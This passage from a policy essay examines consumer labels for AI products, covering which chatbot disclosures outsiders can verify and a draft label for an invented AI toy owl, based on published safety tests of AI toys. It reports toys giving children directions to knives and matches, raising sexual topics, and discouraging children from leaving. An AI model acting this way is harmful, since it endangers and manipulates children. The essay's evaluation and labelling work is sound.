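| The developer used no personal data in training | No | A checker needs the training data |
| The developer had consent or licences for its data | No | A checker needs contracts and records |
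| The company deletes conversations after 30 days | No | A checker needs access to servers and backups |

Error rates are the most promising item for a label, because a tester needs only the product to measure them. If a product gets 100 of 1,000 suitable questions wrong, its true error rate on questions of that kind is probably between 8% and 12%. Rare failures are harder to find. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Testers also have to write new questions, because a model may have been trained on published ones, which would inflate its score. They must repeat the tests after updates, as device laboratories must.

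Recording network traffic reveals less about a chatbot than about many other apps, because a chatbot has to send the user's words to a server to answer them.

Claims about training data are the hardest to check. A model may have learned from a document without repeating it, and, as Shen and colleagues note, models can piece together a passage that never appeared whole in their training data. Canaries, which are meaningless sentences that exist nowhere else, offer firmer evidence. A website owner could publish one and later ask new models to complete it. A model that succeeds has almost certainly learned from that page or a copy of it, but failure does not rule this out.

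Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs of what data a model was trained on. A developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training, then prove that it had used only that data. The proof would confirm which files were used, but not whether anyone had consented to their use. A search for exact matches would also miss text that had been slightly reworded.

Twilio's label for its support chatbot illustrates how much of a typical AI label outsiders cannot test. Of the six entries described earlier, a customer could test two, the guardrails and the route to human support. For the other four, which cover the base model, its training, data sharing and data retention, a customer has to trust Twilio or someone with access to its systems and contracts.

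Shen and colleagues advise legislators to require only disclosures that someone can verify, or else to create the means to verify them. Dropping the unverifiable items would make the label more reliable but less useful, because who receives the data and how long a company keeps it are among the things people most want to know. Checking those items requires an auditor with a right to inspect the company.

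### Publishing for people who are not shopping

Hardly any shoppers will read a training-data summary before choosing a chatbot. xAI uses this point in its lawsuit, arguing that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers and that rivals would benefit instead.

The best reply is that disclosures have legitimate audiences besides consumers. Shen and colleagues want disclosure laws to serve journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can turn technical detail into advice. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech organisation's brief supporting the law, argues that people need to understand these systems as citizens as well as consumers. The California Labor Federation supported AB 2013 because employers might use AI to assess workers and applicants, who have to accept whatever software the employer has bought.

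A published statement also gives investigators something to test. If a company promises to delete conversations after 30 days and a former employee produces older ones, a regulator can pursue the company for making a false claim. The regulator might have no case if the company had never made the promise.

These benefits depend on detail. An illustrator who suspects that a model learned from her drawings might find a dataset's name and collection dates in a good summary, and could then check whether her work was in it. She could not do this with a summary that lists only "publicly available data." Journalists cannot rank companies whose statements differ in format and scope. The European Union has a template for the training-data summaries that makers of general-purpose models must publish, but California does not prescribe a format. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single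 website where every company files its answers, so that outsiders can compare them without searching dozens of corporate help pages.

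## Which lessons carry over to AI-enabled products

A talking toy combines most of the problems that earlier labels faced. It is a connected device with a microphone, it collects data about a child, and its replies come from another company's AI model. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499.

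### A draft label for a toy owl

Suppose a company sells a stuffed owl for children aged five to eight. A child presses its wing and speaks. The owl sends the recording to its maker's server, where a speech company's software turns it into text. The server passes the text to an AI company, along with standing instructions such as "You are a friendly owl talking to a young child." The AI company's model generates a reply, and the owl plays it aloud.

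| Row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data sent away | The child's voice, only while someone presses the wing; first name and age |
| Recipients | The toy maker, Speech Company A and AI Company B |
| Use for training | AI Company B: no. Toy maker: only if a parent agrees |
| Model supplier and version | AI Company B, model 4.1, in use since 2 October 2026 |
| Tests for the intended age group | 100 hour-long conversations with the age set to five, by an independent laboratory |
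| Known failures | Gave directions to matches or knives in 4 of 100 conversations |
| Off switch for the AI | Yes, in the parents' app; recorded stories still play |
| Length of support | Security updates and conversation until 31 December 2029, with no subscription |
| Date of last test | 9 October 2026 |

*An invented label for an invented toy.*

Some of these rows already exist on labels for connected devices, while others would be new.

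| Row | Can a buyer understand it? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it stay true after an update? | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent away | Yes | Partly, from network traffic | Usually, but an update could turn on another sensor | Copy from device labels |
| Recipients | Yes | Only the first recipient | Until the maker changes suppliers | Copy from device labels |
| Use for training | Mostly | No, without contracts and records | Until the companies change their terms | On Twilio's label, but untested |
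| Model supplier and version | The name, but not what the version means | Not reliably | No | On Twilio's label, but untested |
| Tests for the intended age group | Only if all toys take the same test | Yes, by repeating the test | No | None for toys |
| Known failures | Yes, in plain words | Yes, with enough conversations | No | None |
| Off switch for the AI | Yes | Yes, by trying it | Usually | Adapt from device labels |
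| Length of support | Yes | Only by waiting | Yes, unless the AI company withdraws its model | Copy the security date and add one for the AI |
| Date of last test | Yes | Yes, from the laboratory's records | The date does, but the result may not | Adapt from security certificates |

Label entries about data tend to stay true for longer than entries about how a product behaves, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone who buys a talking toy owl can test how it talks, though the next update may make the result obsolete.

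### What carries over from earlier labels

Standard terms are as useful for toys as for other devices. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, bought four AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and could fully test three. Each listened in a different way:

- Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, recorded only while somebody held down a button in its paw.
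- Miko 3, a small robot, started recording when it detected "Hey Miko" and continued for ten seconds after the person stopped speaking.
- Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio, recorded everything nearby whenever it was on, and several times interrupted the researchers' own conversations.

All three makers could truthfully write "voice" on a label. If they had to choose from "while pressed", "after a wake word" and "always", parents could see how the products differ.

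The makers also differed in how much they disclosed about who receives the data. Curio's privacy policy named four companies, Miko's listed only types, such as business and advertising partners, and the researchers found no policy covering Kumma's data. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites audits of ChatGPT add-ons in which only 5.8% disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy. A label could require makers to name recipients, but outsiders could check only some of those names. Researchers can record what chatbots send, as that paper does for the 20 most popular, but the owl's traffic would show data going only to its maker's server, not on to the speech and AI companies.

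Outside checks matter even for something as simple as an off switch. In 2025 Miko sold a screen-time limit that applied only to part of its phone app. When researchers set it to 30 minutes, the robot kept working. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, a robotic pet called Ropet took photographs in a mode that its maker says prevents them. In the same tests, parents could turn off Miko 3's chatbot completely (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Without testing, all three controls would look equally good on a label.

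An end date for security updates also carries over, but it does not tell parents how long the toy's chatbot will work. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its 2025 findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Such a suspension may protect children, but it also means that a toy maker cannot guarantee on its own that the chatbot will keep working. The row should therefore cover security updates, the chatbot service and any fee. The chatbot in Alilo's plastic bunny, another toy in the 2026 tests, costs $4.99 a month.

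Nine rows are too many for a small box. Cranor and colleagues showed 518 people labels for three invented thermostats. The simplest version had only a security mark and a QR code, the second added a few facts, and the third was the full Carnegie Mellon label. People strongly preferred the two more detailed versions and mostly understood them. Few scanned the code, even after the researchers had explained its purpose. The box should therefore show at least when the owl listens, who receives the child's words, whether parents can turn off the AI, and when support ends. The test results change too often to print, but an online shop could show them beside the price.

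A fair comparison in a shop also requires the age on the label to match the age in the advertising. Many of the Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three but gave the intended age as 16 to 18. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, describes cuddly toys labelled 13+ whose advertisements show children aged three to eight. Without a rule requiring the ages to match, the owl's maker could sell it for toddlers after testing it for teenagers.

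### What tests of AI toys have found

No consumer label has a tested row for how a toy behaves in conversation. In the nearest precedent, a study by Zhu and colleagues, patients preferred hypothetical smartwatches with high accuracy. Published tests of AI toys show what a row on conversation could contain.

PIRG's researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid mature topics or refer the user to an adult. Kumma's safeguards failed in the longer conversations, and the toy brought up sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned.

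| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Sexually explicit in long conversations; gave directions to knives, pills and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo bunny | Sexually explicit answers | Sexually explicit answers again; gave directions to bleach and knives |
| Miko 3 | Deflected most questions, but gave directions to matches; sometimes discouraged users from leaving | Less likely to protest when users left |

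*Selected results of PIRG's tests, from Murray and colleagues, Daily Voice and Giella.*

FoloToy withdrew Kumma after the first tests and had it back on sale with a corrected chatbot by the end of November 2025, according to The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025). A warning printed on the box that month might soon have been out of date. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after its 2025 results, but its bunny failed again. A new test is therefore needed to confirm that a maker has fixed a fault.

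Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the testers pursued some subjects few children would raise. But polite questions alone would make the test too easy. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), children who played with Curio's toys tested and provoked the toys when the conversation broke down.

Common Sense Media tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, and judged 27% of their replies unsuitable for children. In its poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report, but the two figures are not comparable because the first is a share of replies, many of them to deliberately difficult questions, and the second is a share of parents. Neither measures how often a toy fails in ordinary play. The poll also found that 33% did not know whether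 their child's toy had said anything inappropriate, which is more useful for judging whether parents need a label. Parents who never hear a bad reply cannot return the toy because of it or warn others about the brand.

### How AI behaviour differs from data practices

A company can state on a label how long it keeps recordings because it chooses that period. But an AI-enabled product can also behave in ways its maker didn't choose. If an AI-enabled toy owl says where to find matches in four conversations out of 100, the maker can discover this only by testing.

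The result also depends on the information the maker gives the model about its user. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safety, tone and suitability for the age group. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. When an instruction gave the child's age, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

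The average improvement of 1.67 points was about three times the gap between the best and worst models without the instruction. A toy maker's instructions can therefore matter more than its choice of model, and parents can learn little about how the toy will behave from the supplier's name. Without the instruction, 88% of answers were pitched at the wrong level for a child, while 13.5% encouraged or enabled something inappropriate, so the low scores do not mean that most answers were dangerous.

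The same model may also have to tell a story, explain a sum and respond to a child who is being hurt, and doing one of these well is weak evidence that it will do the others well. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or relative without excluding the one who might be responsible. Telling a child to ask a grown-up is sensible when the question is about matches, but it could be bad advice here. Answers also got worse during some longer conversations, and several smaller models did much worse in Urdu than in English, so a test in one language may not protect a child who speaks another.

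Some failures come from parts of the toy other than the AI model. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over. It then began discussing the game, with the user's age set to five. Testing the model with typed prompts would miss this, so a laboratory has to talk to the finished toy.

Connected devices without AI can also be changed remotely. Some device manufacturers told Cranor and colleagues that they imagined using updates to turn on undisclosed sensors. But a device maker controls its own updates, while an AI company may replace the model behind a toy without the toy maker doing anything. Owners can sometimes change the model too. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default but let users choose other models, and with one from Mistral it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match.

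The owl's maker could reduce this problem by contracting for a fixed version of the model and testing any replacement before using it. The label should also give the date of the last model change, as the invented label does. If that date is later than the last test, parents and reviewers know the test result is for a different model.

There is also no agreed way to measure many of the harms. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on child safety and found failure rates from 2% to 58%. Differences that large could help a label distinguish products, but only four of the test's 12 categories concern a child using the AI. The others concern people who want to use it to harm children, so the overall rate could mislead someone choosing a toy. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. When a second parent judged a sample of the answers, the two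 parents agreed on 78% of the verdicts.

A label can avoid some of this disagreement by counting narrowly defined failures, such as telling a child where to find knives, instead of "inappropriate" replies. Even then, a result of no failures is easy to misread. If a laboratory found none in 100 hour-long conversations, failures could still occur in as many as 3% of such conversations. At that rate, a child who talked to the owl for an hour a day might experience about one failure a month.

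Emotional attachment is even harder to cover on a label. Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving, and Murray and colleagues point out that nobody has yet followed children long enough to know how such toys affect their development. The owl's label has no row for attachment. It could state whether the owl remembers a child between conversations or calls itself a friend, but not whether either will harm the child.

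### Three designs for the owl

Parents want different things from AI toys, which is the best argument for a descriptive label. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% wanted an AI toy to save no data, while 27% would accept storage if they could view and delete the data. Some 22% wanted a toy to be a companion, while 56% did not. A list of facts lets parents choose without anyone deciding for them how to weigh privacy against companionship. It works less well for test results, because few parents would know whether four failures in 100 conversations is good.

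A grade would solve that problem if every toy took the same test. A parent could compare an A with a C in seconds, much as French shoppers did with food. But the grades would have to be broad, because with only 100 test conversations per toy, one that failed four times and one that failed seven could easily be equally safe.

Common Sense Media already publishes a graded rating, but its grade covers too much. It rates AI toys as a group "Unacceptable" overall, based on eight principles ranging from children's safety to fairness. This is clear advice not to buy one, but it does not help anyone choose between the three toys Common Sense Media tested. Miko, meanwhile, cites PIRG's finding that Miko's safeguards were the most consistent. Both assessments could be right, because a toy can have better safeguards than its rivals and still encourage attachment. A grade for conversation safety alone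 would be easier to interpret.

A seal with a live page best suits a product that changes after it is sold. Kumma could have lost its seal in November 2025 and regained it after passing a new test. Online shops could remove a toy as soon as its seal lapsed, without anyone having to scan a code.

People may think a seal covers more than it does. Miko cites its "kidSAFE+ COPPA" certification in defending Miko 3's safety, but COPPA is the American law on children's online privacy and does not govern what a toy tells a child about matches. *AI Safety Risk Label, V2.0*, a mock-up for home AI products, could cause similar confusion by putting the Cyber Trust Mark, which covers security, on the same label as the AI's accuracy. It reports no test with consumers.

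For the owl, a live seal is better for conversation safety, because a printed result could become false overnight. A descriptive label is better for data. A grade can wait until laboratories agree on a test. But people tend to judge unlabelled products as average, so the makers of the worst toys could stay out of any voluntary scheme without buyers thinking much worse of their products.

### The case for a minimum standard

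The child most at risk from an unsafe toy cannot read its label. American law already requires independent testing of children's products, so parents do not have to compare the lead content of toys. Laboratories test for choking hazards by checking whether a part fits inside a tube 1.25 inches wide and 2.25 inches long, about the size of a small child's throat. Toys for children under three may not contain parts that fit.

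Nobody has such a simple test for conversation, but parts of the owl are nearly as easy to check. A laboratory can test whether the off switch works and whether the microphone records only when someone presses the wing. A regulator could write a short list of directions that no toy should give a five-year-old, and require the toy to get through a set number of long conversations without giving any of them. Alilo's bunny would have failed this test, though passing it would not guarantee that the owl is safe in every conversation.

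California and New York have chosen temporary bans instead. California's lasts four years from 1 January 2027 and covers toys for children under 16. New York's lasts five years from 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 and under. Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the California bill, says the pause gives the state time to get protections right. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that the ban only postpones legislators' decision about how to regulate the toys. That objection is strong if nobody uses the four years to develop a test.

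The California ban could also change how makers design toys. It covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), so a toy that retained nothing from earlier conversations might be exempt. That design could be an improvement. Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts in 2025, and Murray and colleagues thought this made it less engaging but left fewer openings for inappropriate topics.

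Shops can act faster than legislatures. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had criticised after its 2026 tests. Publishing the results therefore protected some families who never saw them. By 3 December Amazon had gone further and required advance approval for every brand of AI toy. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares this to Amazon's screening of fire extinguishers and life jackets.

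Amazon has not made clear how it will decide which toys to approve, and the campaign group Fairplay wants it to make the process public. Amazon removed both Miko's and Alilo's toys, although the two companies' toys had performed very differently in PIRG's tests. A published standard would let a careful maker show that its toy should be allowed back on sale, and other shops could use it too.

Even a good standard would leave some decisions to parents. When researchers set the age to five and asked the toy Miko 3 whether the Bible really happened, it described the stories as "a mix of history and imagination". Some parents would be happy with that answer, and others would want to discuss the subject themselves. A regulator has no good reason to choose between them, but both could learn from a label that the toy talks about religion.
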